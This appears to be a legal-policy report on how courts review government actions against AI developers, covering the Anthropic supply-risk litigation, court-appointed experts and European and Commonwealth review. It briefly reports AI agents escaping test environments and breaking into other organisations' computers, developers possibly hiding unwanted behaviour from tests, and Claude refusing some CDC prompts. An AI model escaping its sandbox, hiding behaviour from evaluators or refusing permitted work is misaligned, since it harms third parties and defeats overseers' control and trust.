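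The text leaves room for both readings. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary", which favours the majority. Henderson can point to the words listed alongside "manipulate", since sabotage and malicious functions are things a supplier hides. The majority's reading is very broad, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so "manipulates" its product in this sense. Little would then limit the Secretary except his own findings that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work.

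### Deference to the Secretary

The majority left Hegseth's finding on less intrusive measures in place. Katsas concluded that the Secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because balancing the risks of a new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same three judges had reasoned similarly in April when they refused to suspend the exclusion. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

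The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. It also held that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

### What the wording explains

The different definitions account for much of the split. The definition Lin applied required an adversary who might subvert a system, while the D.C. Circuit's required only a person who might manipulate one. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

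The definitions also explain why the judges treated the same incidents differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had found that Claude refused some of its prompts. Lin gave this little weight because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem, and nobody suspected malice. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in the military operation during a conversation with another contractor, but Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection. These facts almost fully answer a charge of sabotage, but they do less to address the worry that a tool may not work when soldiers need it.

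### What judicial attitude explains

Both statutes require the finding on less intrusive measures in the same words, so the definitions cannot explain the disagreement over that finding. Lin wanted evidence that Hegseth had considered alternatives, such as not buying Claude. The Department answered that Anthropic could still be a subcontractor. Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum never raised this problem and that ordinary contracting rules already seem to address it.

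The same First Amendment applies in both courts, but Lin was also reviewing the order to every agency and the ban on contractors' dealings, neither of which resembles an ordinary purchasing decision. Even so, she and the majority disagreed about the motive for the designation itself. Anthropic's refusal and its public statement came on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which one prompted the designation. Lin had one strong piece of evidence from government lawyers, who told her that the Department feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. Accepting the Department's terms would therefore not have removed the alleged risk, which makes the contract a less convincing reason for the designation.

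The judges also disagreed about urgency. In August the D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai, a company that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". As Lin read that decision, the government must give such a company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before it acts, unless it shows a particular need for speed. She found no such need in Anthropic's case. Hegseth had formally declared an urgent need, as the 2018 Act allows, and the majority accepted a hearing afterwards. The urgency is hard to believe, because the Department wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

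How far each judge believed the officials explains the rulings better than party loyalty does. Trump nominated Katsas and Rao, but the first President Bush nominated Henderson. Lin compared the officials' explanation with their emails, posts and later conduct, while the majority asked whether the Department had enough support for its fears. The majority's approach suits honest officials making hard predictions, but it would catch few dishonest ones.

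### What the judges needed to know about AI

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons. In her March ruling, Lin wrote that this policy question was "not for this Court to answer" (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*).

Lin needed a few facts about installed models, such as whether the supplier can access them and who tests them. Sworn statements supplied these facts, and the government's most alarming claim disappeared within about two weeks of the first filings. Technical training would not have improved her answer. She also noted that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if the Department had asked it beforehand, which is a practical argument for early notice. The D.C. Circuit needed even fewer facts, because Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude.

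A developer might be able to hide unwanted behaviour in a new model from tests, and researchers have not settled how often tests would catch it. Lin did not have to decide that question, because the government produced no evidence that the Department's testing was inadequate, and because the Department decides when to install a new model.

At the D.C. Circuit hearing, the same uncertainty helped the government. Judge Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to every large language model, including those of the rivals the Department was turning to, so they are a poor reason to exclude one supplier. A judge can see this by comparing the companies, without knowing how neural networks work.

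The cases are weak evidence of how judges would review an AGI authority, because no one asked these courts to decide the harder question of whether a test result predicts a catastrophe.

### The timetable

| Date in 2026 | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| 26 March | Lin blocks the government's actions for the time being | |
| 8 April | | Judges refuse a stay but speed up the case |
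| 19 May | | Hearing |
| 30 July | Hearing | |
| 27 August | Judgment, after 171 days | |
| 25 September | | Judgment, after 200 days |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The court took 200 days, which was fast compared with the 17 months it typically takes over agency cases but too slow to matter much for the transition. On 5 March the Department had given its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, a period that would have ended around 1 September. The judges asked for extra written arguments in May, and again in June after combining the case with a second petition from Anthropic. Judge Henderson would have refused the second round.

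Lin took 17 days to grant interim relief restoring the position that existed before 27 February under the older statute and the presidential order, and the government did not ask a higher court for an emergency stay. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse equivalent relief under the 2018 Act. While these rulings stood, the Department could keep excluding Claude from its own work, but it could not enforce the much wider ban.

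The Clearinghouse recorded no decision on the rehearing request by mid-November. Judges seldom grant these requests. The government's appeal of Lin's March ruling had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit. Because the two statutes differ, both results could survive.

### The Frontier AI Commission with these judges

The hypothetical Commission would be a regulator stopping a company's own work, so it could not rely on a buyer's freedom to choose its suppliers. Lin drew a similar distinction. Courts give the government more leeway on free speech claims when it acts as an employer or customer, but she held that blacklisting Anthropic was an exercise of sovereign power. The D.C. Circuit's remarks in April about an active war would also help the Commission less in peacetime.

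The Commission's statute covers any system that "poses" an unreasonable risk, without mentioning the developer's intent. Good faith would therefore be no defence, just as Anthropic's noble intentions did not help it under the 2018 Act. That is right for a safety law, because careful people can build dangerous systems. But leaving out intent removes one of the words that protected Anthropic in California, so the statute needs other protections against a hostile government.

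Congress could require the Commission to name the milder measures it considered, explain why each would fail, and send Congress a copy of the explanation. The statute could state that a bare assertion is grounds for cancelling the order. Congress could also bar officials from writing the risk assessment of a company they are negotiating with. A judge as deferential as Katsas could enforce these rules without second-guessing national security judgments.

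## Who could help judges with technical evidence?

Judge Lin could decide Anthropic's case with little technical knowledge. A judge reviewing an AGI authority, however, might have to decide whether officials interpreted a dangerous-capability test sensibly, and might want someone to explain the test. American judges already have three ways to appoint such a person, but they seldom use them.

### Experts, masters and advisers

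| | Who appoints | What the person may do | How the parties can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed expert (Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence) | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | Study the dispute, report findings and testify | Question the expert before and at trial, and call their own experts |
| Special master (Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure) | The judge, after hearing the parties | Hold hearings, take evidence and recommend findings | Object to the report, after which the judge normally decides disputed facts afresh |
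| Technical adviser (the court's inherent power) | The judge | Explain technical matters to the judge in private | Only as far as the judge allows |

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge can appoint any expert who agrees to serve, including one neither side proposed. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in shares the judge sets.

Special masters have the most power, and appeals courts object when a judge hands over too much of a case. In 1997 the judge in the government's lawsuit over Microsoft's bundling of its web browser with Windows appointed Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to take evidence and propose findings. Microsoft had not agreed to this, and the D.C. Circuit ended the appointment a few months later.

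The leading case on advisers is *Reilly v. United States* (1988), about the lost future earnings of a child injured at birth. By his own account, the trial judge telephoned an economist at Brown University and told him only that the case concerned an infant's birth injury and loss of earning capacity. The economist asked whether the child was Heather Reilly. Cecil and Willging recount in *Court-Appointed Experts* that the appeals court upheld the judge's power to appoint him but expected such appointments to be "hen's teeth rare". An adviser may not contribute evidence, so the parties have no right to cross-examine him. The appeals court recommended that judges put the adviser's full job description on the record and have him swear afterwards that he kept to the ground rules.

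### How often judges ask for help

Cecil and Willging surveyed every active federal trial judge in 1988. Of the 431 who replied, 86 had appointed an expert under Rule 706, 45 of them only once. Yet 87 per cent of the judges who answered a second question thought such experts could help in some cases. Asked why appointments were rare, 50 of 81 judges said the step was extraordinary. Another common reason was respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties rather than the judge produce the evidence.

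Later surveys also found judges reluctant to appoint their own experts. Jurs (2012), in *Questions from the Bench and Independent Experts*, cites a 1998 survey in which 74 per cent of federal judges said they would not appoint a Rule 706 expert. In his own survey of judges in Iowa, Nebraska and North Dakota, 26 of 118 had appointed an independent expert. Most said such appointments were rare because judges worried about interfering with the adversarial system, and many of those who wrote in their own reason named the cost.

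Judges who appoint an expert usually agree with the expert. In Cecil and Willging's interviews, the result went against the expert's guidance in only two of 58 cases. This is less worrying given that judges tend to appoint an expert when the parties' own experts are deadlocked, and that 21 of the judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only or even the main influence. Still, whoever picks the expert may be deciding the case.

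### The breast-implant panel

The most ambitious American experiment with neutral scientific experts began in 1996. Thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had given them immune and connective tissue diseases, and Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama had been assigned some 27,000 federal cases for joint preparation. In 1994 a defendant had suggested a national panel of experts, but Pointer declined, partly because the science was changing quickly. In 1996 the women's lawyers asked for one. According to *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), they feared that judges elsewhere would otherwise exclude their experts and keep the cases from reaching a jury.

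Pointer appointed six people to find candidates, and then appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist to review the science. The parties sent them more than 35 feet of paper. In November 1998 the four experts reported that the existing studies did not link the implants to the diseases. Lawyers for both sides then questioned them on video for eight days, so that courts across the country could use the testimony.

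The panel cost about $940,000, of which the judiciary paid $734,000. The parties paid at least $1.16 million more for two lawyers to represent the experts, who had never been cross-examined. The process took more than three years, though most of the experts thought firmer deadlines could have cut it to one.

The report was of high quality, and later independent reviews reached the same conclusions. Its effect on the litigation is harder to measure because cases settled at about the same rate before and after it. But claims for the disputed diseases lost much of their value, and judges cited the report when they excluded testimony blaming the implants. The videos were still unfinished in March 2001, after most of the cases had settled.

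Judge Robert Jones in Oregon chose a quicker method for about 70 cases. A medical professor, who was also his first cousin, found four technical advisers for him. They reported in four months, and the parties paid about $76,000. Jones added safeguards that the law did not require, including written questions and a hearing where lawyers could question the advisers. In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996) he called the process "unique in federal practice to date". The adviser on epidemiology thought the women's epidemiologists had generally used sound methods, but Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds.

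### A court that only finds facts

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" to take scientific disputes out of ordinary politics. In 1976 a task force advising President Ford designed an experiment to test the idea, by then called a science court. Experts on each side would argue in public before a neutral referee and could challenge the other side's factual claims. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields would then state what was known and what was not. *Proposed Science Court*, which defends the idea and suggests refinements, notes that each finding would stand only until new evidence arose.

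Kantrowitz (1977) explained in *Science Court Experiment* that the panel would make no decisions and recommend no policy. Scientists would settle the facts, and elected officials would then weigh the values. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so cleanly, since somebody has to choose which facts to ask about and how much uncertainty to tolerate.

The federal government never ran the experiment. Ford lost office within months of the task force's report, and the states did not take the idea much further. Minnesota's governor offered a science court on the health effects of a high-voltage power line, but farmers along the route also wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line, and the hearing never took place.

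An AI dispute would raise the same problem. Whether a model gives "useful" help with a pandemic virus depends on how much help counts as useful. Narrower questions, such as whether a test measures skill or only recall of published answers, would fit the procedure well. Temporary findings would also suit a technology that changes this fast. An AGI authority could hold such a hearing before setting a threshold, and the findings would then be part of the record a court later reviewed.

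### Courts with their own experts

Some countries build expertise into the court. The nearest American example is the Federal Circuit, which Congress created in 1982 to hear nearly all patent appeals. Its judges need no scientific training, though several have it, and they mostly learn by hearing similar cases for years. The court made patent law more uniform but also developed doctrines of its own. In 2006 and 2007 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected its approach to granting patent owners injunctions and its test for whether an invention is too obvious to patent.

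The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal hears cases in panels of three, usually a judge or senior lawyer and two members who may be economists, accountants or business people. All three decide the case. In 2018 a panel set aside fines of nearly £90 million that the competition regulator had imposed on Pfizer and Flynn Pharma over the price of an epilepsy drug, finding fault with the regulator's economic reasoning about whether the price was unfair. Specialist judges do not guarantee speed, however. The regulator fined the companies again in 2022, and the Tribunal did not rule again until November 2024, almost eight years after the original fines.

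Sweden's land and environment courts go furthest. A legally trained judge sits with a technical judge, typically an engineer or scientist, and two expert members, and the courts can change a permit's terms themselves. In 2018 one of these courts advised the government against a nuclear waste repository unless the applicant produced more evidence that its copper canisters would resist corrosion, although Sweden's radiation safety regulator had recommended approval. American judges had deferred to nuclear regulators on similar predictions. The Swedish government approved the project anyway in 2022, and the court granted the environmental permit in 2024.

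The court's technical members gave it the confidence to question the regulator's conclusion as well as its reasoning. This is useful when the court is right, but it adds a second layer of expert politics when the court is wrong. An American version would struggle to find enough work, because an AGI authority would probably issue too few major halts for judges to learn from repetition the way Federal Circuit judges do. Technical staff attached to an existing court would be cheaper. Judge Leventhal, who wanted judges to study the science in the leaded petrol case, suggested scientific aides for appeals courts in 1974, but generalist courts did not take up the idea.

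### The record limits what an expert can add

The implant cases were ordinary lawsuits, in which the judge or jury finds the facts and an expert's new evidence can decide the outcome. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the agency's record, so a court-appointed expert can explain what a test in that record measures but generally cannot run a better one and offer the result as proof that the agency was wrong.

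This limit makes informal advisers a better fit for agency cases than Rule 706 experts, because advisers give no evidence. Even if an adviser would have chosen a different test, the standard of review stays the same, and the judge can ask only whether the agency reasonably explained its choice.

Courts accept new evidence on some questions. A company asking for a stay can submit statements about the harm it will suffer, because the agency's file seldom covers this. Lin also accepted background on the technology. An expert could testify on these points, but many challenges to an AGI authority would start in an appeals court like the D.C. Circuit, which hardly ever hears witnesses.

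### Finding neutral AI experts

Pointer's selection panel spent about half its time screening candidates for conflicts of interest, and Hooper and colleagues report that toxicologists without ties to the manufacturers were hard to find. Despite the screening, one of the chosen experts took a $750 honorarium from a former implant maker for attending a meeting. The women's lawyers asked Pointer to throw out the experts' report. He refused and took some of the blame for unclear instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Refuses to Reject Report That Found Breast Implants Safe*.

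Neutral experts on AI would be harder to find. Most people who have trained very large models did so at a handful of companies, and many still hold shares in them. Academic researchers often depend on those companies for funding, computing power or access to models. The implant panel's questionnaire also treated taking a fixed public position, or having to review one's own work, as a possible bias. Applied strictly, those criteria would exclude many researchers who have warned about AI catastrophe or dismissed the idea, and any evaluator whose tests the authority had used.

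A judge could relax the standard by accepting past ties if the expert disclosed them and held no current financial interest. One of the implant experts suggested keeping rosters of experts who had already been screened. Congress could fund such a roster for AI, with security clearances arranged in advance, so that a judge would not have to start looking after a developer sued.

### Software that reads the record

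Judges have begun to use AI tools themselves. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reported on a December 2025 random-sample survey. Of the 112 judges who replied, 62 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their work, 15.5 per cent used AI to review documents, and only 5 per cent used AI daily. Only 22 per cent of the judges contacted replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. One judge said a law clerk had asked an AI tool for a legal memo, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

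Caputo argues that courts now often check little more than whether a paper trail exists, and that AI could let them query a huge agency record with little effort and test the assumptions behind a decision. He thinks current systems could do this if they drew only on the record and people tested them for the task. *AI Tools for an Overburdened Regulatory System*, an April op-ed in RealClearPolicy, goes further and proposes that software assess whether a rule exceeds the agency's statutory authority. Its author, who runs a healthcare finance consultancy, gives no evidence of how accurate such assessments are. *Loper Bright* requires judges to use their independent judgement on that question, so software could at most help them prepare.

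Searching the record is the more promising use of AI because it adds no evidence. A tool could list every page on which staff discussed milder measures, and the judge could check each one. But nobody should put classified pages into a commercial product, and the company that makes the tool may have a stake in the case. ChatGPT was the second most popular tool in the survey, and a judge hearing a dispute between OpenAI and its regulator should not use it to read the record. The parties also cannot correct a summary they never see. Some judges have kept a record of their conversations with technical advisers and given it to both sides, and a judge who used AI could do the same with the judge's questions and the tool's answers.

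### An adviser in the Frontier AI Commission case

Suppose the Commission relies on a test in which the model outscored specialists on one step of growing a virus. The judge could appoint an adviser with a security clearance and ask in writing whether the testers used the version of the model that the developer was training, whether they gave it hints, and whether isolated machines with inspectors present would have removed the danger that the staff described.

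The adviser might notice that the staff called the model's work unaided, although their own logs show testers correcting it. A judge reading alone could easily miss this but could verify it once the adviser pointed to the pages. Under *State Farm*, that contradiction could be enough to overturn the order. The adviser could also explain that the staff had good reasons to distrust isolated machines, which would help the Commission.

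Speed would matter more than the size of the panel. The Oregon advisers took four months, and a delay that long would cost this developer more than $3 billion, at $27 million a day. One adviser from a screened roster could answer a few questions within about ten days, in time for the ruling on a stay. Both sides should then have a day or two to respond to the unclassified answers, and lawyers with security clearances should have the same time to respond to the classified ones. If the adviser and the Commission's staff still disagreed about what the logs meant, and both readings were reasonable, the judge would have to accept the Commission's reading.

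## How do European and Commonwealth courts review regulators?

An American judge who reviews the Commission's halt asks whether the Commission explained it properly. A European judge often also applies proportionality review, asking whether the halt was necessary and whether its burdens were too great for what it achieved. Canadian and Australian judges disagree about who decides what an agency's statute means.

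### The four steps of proportionality

British judges traditionally asked for much less. In *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), a town council let a cinema open on Sundays only if it admitted no children under 15. The cinema lost because the court would intervene only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Wednesbury unreasonableness is still the default test, and few challengers can meet it. But since 2000, judges have applied proportionality when a measure limits a right under the European Convention on Human Rights, including a company's right to property.

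The leading case is *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the Treasury ordered every financial business in Britain to stop dealing with Bank Mellat because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2013), the trial judge found that the bank had unknowingly served two companies involved in the programme, despite its careful procedures. Lord Sumption, for the majority, asked four questions.

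1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could the government have used a less intrusive measure?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*, the UK Supreme Court ruled five to four against the Treasury's restrictions on an Iranian bank, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*. The Treasury lost because any bank might unknowingly serve a weapons buyer and comparable Iranian banks could still trade in London, as JD Supra's *Iranian bank restrictions* explains. It also lost, by six to three, for giving the bank no notice. The bank then claimed damages, which the APA does not offer, and the government settled in 2019.

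Lord Reed dissented on both points, but UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) treats his opinion as the best guide to the test. He cited US Justice Blackmun's warning that anyone with a little imagination can think of a milder measure. He therefore asked whether a milder measure could be used without "unacceptably compromising" the aim.

Proportionality differs most sharply from hard look review when officials have not addressed an issue. Under *State Farm*, an agency that never discussed an obvious alternative loses, even if its decision was right. In a 2007 case about a Belfast sex shop, the House of Lords held that a council did not have to mention the shop's rights when it refused a licence, because what mattered was whether the refusal violated them. When officials never considered the question, judges give their decision less weight and weigh the competing interests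 themselves.

### Would a milder measure have done?

The Frontier AI Commission's aim of preventing a catastrophe is plainly important enough. The Commission could have trouble showing a rational connection if two rivals were training systems that scored just as high, because it would have to explain why it halted only one of the three. The Treasury lost because it had no good answer to that sort of question.

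The dispute would mostly be about the developer's proposal to continue on isolated machines with inspectors present. If the order ignored the proposal, an American court could cancel it, but the Commission could issue it again with better reasons. A court applying proportionality would have to decide whether the proposal would have protected the public well enough, so the Commission might win even if the order ignored the proposal, or lose even if it gave careful reasons for rejecting it.

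The answer depends on what the Commission fears. If it fears that the system will break into other computers during training, using isolated machines removes much of the danger. If it fears that a customer will use the finished model to make a virus, it could let the training finish and forbid release until the safeguards pass a test, which would cost the developer far less than a halt. The Commission's best reply is probably that a trained model is valuable and someone could steal it from the company's servers.

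The fair balance is harder to assess because the judge has to compare the developer's loss with a disaster whose probability nobody can measure. A judge who doubts the Commission's break-even analysis has no better estimate to replace it with, and would probably defer.

### How much discretion may an EU agency hold?

EU law also limits the powers that lawmakers can give an independent agency. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, let private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the bill in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court could check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make economic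 policy, because that would transfer responsibility to bodies that had no such role under the treaty.

Britain relied on *Meroni* after the financial crisis, when the EU let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ban short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. According to Stanley's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, ESMA could act if national authorities had not dealt with a threat to orderly markets or financial stability. It also had to consult other bodies and review each ban at least every three months.

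The Court of Justice upheld the power in 2014, calling ESMA's powers "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review" (quoted in Repasi, *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, 2014). The Advocate General, who advises the court, had recommended striking the power down for a different reason, because he thought it went beyond harmonising national laws. He described the task as weighing the benefits of independent agencies against the danger of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power", according to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014).

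An independent EU agency with the Frontier AI Commission's statute would be open to challenge under *Meroni* because the statute gives no further criteria for "unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm." European lawmakers would probably have to list the factors the agency must weigh, name the bodies it must consult and make each halt expire unless renewed. American law requires only an intelligible principle, and the statute's phrase easily meets that test. The ESMA conditions would still be worth copying in America, since a judge can tell whether officials met them without reassessing their forecasts.

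### Precaution without proof

In 1998 EU ministers withdrew approval for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. They feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. Pfizer, the only producer, sued. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk, and Pfizer accused the ministers of pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons, as Times Higher Education reported.

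In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected all of Pfizer's claims against an EU decision. It held that officials may act before anyone proves harm, but not against a purely hypothetical risk. They need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and may overrule their scientific advisers if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight. The court treated how much risk the public should bear as a political choice.

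This would help an AGI authority more than *Ethyl* does, because the principle applies across EU health and environmental law and does not depend on the wording of one statute. It would also help at the start of a case. In June 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the antibiotic ban during the case, because economic interests could not outweigh public health. Pfizer lost the case more than three years later.

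Outsiders can use the principle against a lenient regulator too. Sweden challenged the EU's approval of paraquat, a weedkiller, and in 2007 the court annulled the approval, partly because officials had not properly considered a possible link to Parkinson's disease. An EU government can sue without showing any injury, a requirement that would defeat most American critics of a lax authority. Citizens and campaign groups have a much harder time bringing cases in the EU courts.

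*Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that EU judges look for a quantitative threshold of risk when they review compliance with the precautionary principle. It considers this test legally appropriate but too narrow for a principle about uncertainty. The criticism is stronger for AI because there is no accepted threshold to apply.

### Checking a prediction

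EU judges are more demanding when regulators predict how a market will develop. Tetra Laval owned Tetra Pak, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, and wanted to buy Sidel, a leading maker of machines for plastic bottles. In 2001 the European Commission blocked the deal because it predicted that Tetra would use its power over carton buyers to push them towards Sidel's machines. The Court of First Instance annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2005.

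The Court of Justice accepted that the European Commission has a margin of discretion on economic questions, but told judges to check its evidence. They must ask whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it is complete, and whether it can support the conclusion (quoted in Lexploria). The evidence mattered even more because the chain of cause and effect stretched far into the future. The judges also held that the European Commission should have considered Tetra's promises about its future conduct, which it had refused on principle to do.

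An AI developer would find this precedent useful, because a prediction that a model's test score will lead to a pandemic involves a longer chain of cause and effect than a prediction about bottling machines. A developer that offered to accept inspectors could also complain if the authority ignored the offer. But in 2023, in a case about a merger of British mobile networks, the Court of Justice held that the European Commission needs to show only that the harm it predicts is more likely than not. Even that standard would be too demanding for a catastrophe, unless the law required the authority to show a probable risk rather than a probable disaster, as Justice Stevens did in the benzene case.

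### The argument over the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) is the best European comparison for an insulated expert authority. The EU's treaties forbid governments to instruct it, and judges have protected its officials from dismissal. In 2019 the Court of Justice annulled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor, who sits on the ECB's governing council, because there was not enough evidence to justify it.

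In 2012, during the euro crisis, the ECB announced that it might buy the government bonds of countries in trouble. Peter Gauweiler, a German politician, and others argued that this was economic policy, which the treaties leave mostly to governments. In *Gauweiler* (2015), the Court of Justice ruled for the ECB. It allowed the bank broad discretion because the programme involved forecasts and technical choices on which experts disagreed. But it required the ECB to examine all relevant facts carefully and impartially and to give adequate reasons.

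The next case, *Weiss* (2018), concerned a far larger programme, under which central banks had bought bonds worth more than €2 trillion. The Court of Justice again found no manifest error. On 5 May 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court refused, by seven votes to one, to follow that ruling. It called the Court of Justice's reasoning on proportionality incomprehensible and held that the ECB had not shown that it weighed its inflation target against the effects on savers, house prices and public budgets. The German court could not give orders to the ECB, so it told the German government and parliament to press for a proportionality assessment and gave Germany's central bank three months before it had to stop taking part.

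The ECB supplied documents, most of them unpublished, showing that it had considered these effects. In July 2020 the German parliament said it was satisfied, and the programme continued unchanged. The European Commission opened a case against Germany over the ruling and dropped it in 2021 after Germany promised to respect EU law.

Critics thought the ruling was dangerous. Just Money described it as German hegemony in "the mantle of democracy". Höpner (2020) defended part of its reasoning. He accepted that EU courts have the last word within the EU's powers, but thought their precedence makes no sense when the limits of those powers are in dispute.

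Both sides have a point, but when the German judges demanded a balancing exercise from an independent body, they got paperwork. The paperwork has some value, since officials who must write down the side effects may notice one they had missed, but it is weak evidence that balancing changes decisions. Without the files, outsiders also could not tell whether the ECB had done the weighing beforehand or reconstructed it later. An American court would have ruled out a later reconstruction under *Overton Park*.

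### Who reviews decisions under the EU AI Act?

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office is an internal department, not an independent agency, so the *Meroni* limits on delegation do not apply to it. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

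The European Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before fining it, according to the Commission's *Article 101*. A fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU judges have unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, meaning that they can cancel, reduce or increase them. In 2022 the General Court used the same power in a competition case to cut Google's fine over Android from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion. For other decisions, the judges can only annul what the Commission decided and leave it to decide again.

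The Act handles milder measures fairly well. The Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. It may first open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments. After *Tetra Laval*, the Commission would be unwise to ignore a serious offer. But Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run, so the Commission would have trouble issuing an order like the one in the running example.

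A developer can also contest the "systemic risk" label, which brings the strictest duties, by presenting evidence about its model. If the Commission applied the label by its own decision, the developer must wait six months before asking for reconsideration, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, but it can sue sooner.

No court has yet reviewed the AI Office's work, and as of early December 2026 developers had no decision to challenge. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, including to some developers of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings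 against both companies but had still sent only requests for information, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

If the Commission fines either company, the first legal question would be whether the Act covers models that escape during tests. The Act exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts on this point. EU judges would settle it themselves, as American judges now would after *Loper Bright*. The companies may also struggle to prepare, because their own engineers could be barred from seeing the Commission's file. Draft procedural rules from October would open it only to outside advisers, according to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (2026).

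Two pending cases at the Court of Justice cite the EU AI Act, but neither involves review of a regulator. Both concern the right to an explanation of an automated decision, according to *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026). One arose from an unpaid bill and involves a Bulgarian telecoms company.

The closest guide is litigation under the EU's other digital laws, which is slow. Amazon sued in 2023 over its designation as a very large online platform and lost in November 2025. The General Court (2026) ruled in July on three challenges by Apple to decisions under the Digital Markets Act, two of them from 2023. X and its parent company sued in February 2026 over a €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act. At this pace, a developer would wait longer for a ruling than the 17 months typical in the D.C. Circuit.

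### Who reads the statute in Canada and Australia?

Canada's Supreme Court has moved in the opposite direction from *Loper Bright*. *Canada v Vavilov* (2019) concerned an official's decision to cancel the citizenship of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false names. Canada gives citizenship to nearly everyone born there, except the children of diplomats and of other "employees" of a foreign government, and the official decided that spies were such employees. The court held that judges should presume that a reasonableness standard applies, even to an agency's reading of its own statute. They ask whether the official's reasons are coherent and fit the law and the facts, without first working out the best reading and comparing the official's reading with it. The reasons must be fuller when the consequences for the person are severe.

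The official still lost because she had relied on an analyst's report that did not address the strong argument that the exception covers only people with diplomatic immunity. Under the same approach, a Canadian version of the Frontier AI Commission could treat a week-long collapse of payment systems as "catastrophic harm" if it answered the developer's argument that the phrase means mass death.

Canadian lawmakers can remove courts' deference to a regulator by giving companies a right to appeal to a court, in which case judges decide questions of law for themselves. Judges also do so for constitutional questions and legal questions of central importance to the whole legal system. The legislature therefore mainly decides whether courts defer, whereas under *Loper Bright* US courts presume that judges decide questions of law and then look for a statute that delegates discretion to the agency.

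Australian courts review regulators more strictly than American ones do. In *City of Enfield v Development Assessment Commission* (2000), a state planning body approved a plant to treat liquid waste. It needed the local council's agreement if the plant was "special industry", roughly one whose smells or emissions would harm the neighbourhood, but it decided the plant was not. The trial judge heard evidence and disagreed. An appeal court thought he should have deferred to the planners, but the High Court, Australia's highest, held that he was right to decide for himself. It considered *Chevron* and declined to adopt it, though it allowed courts to give an expert body's view some weight.

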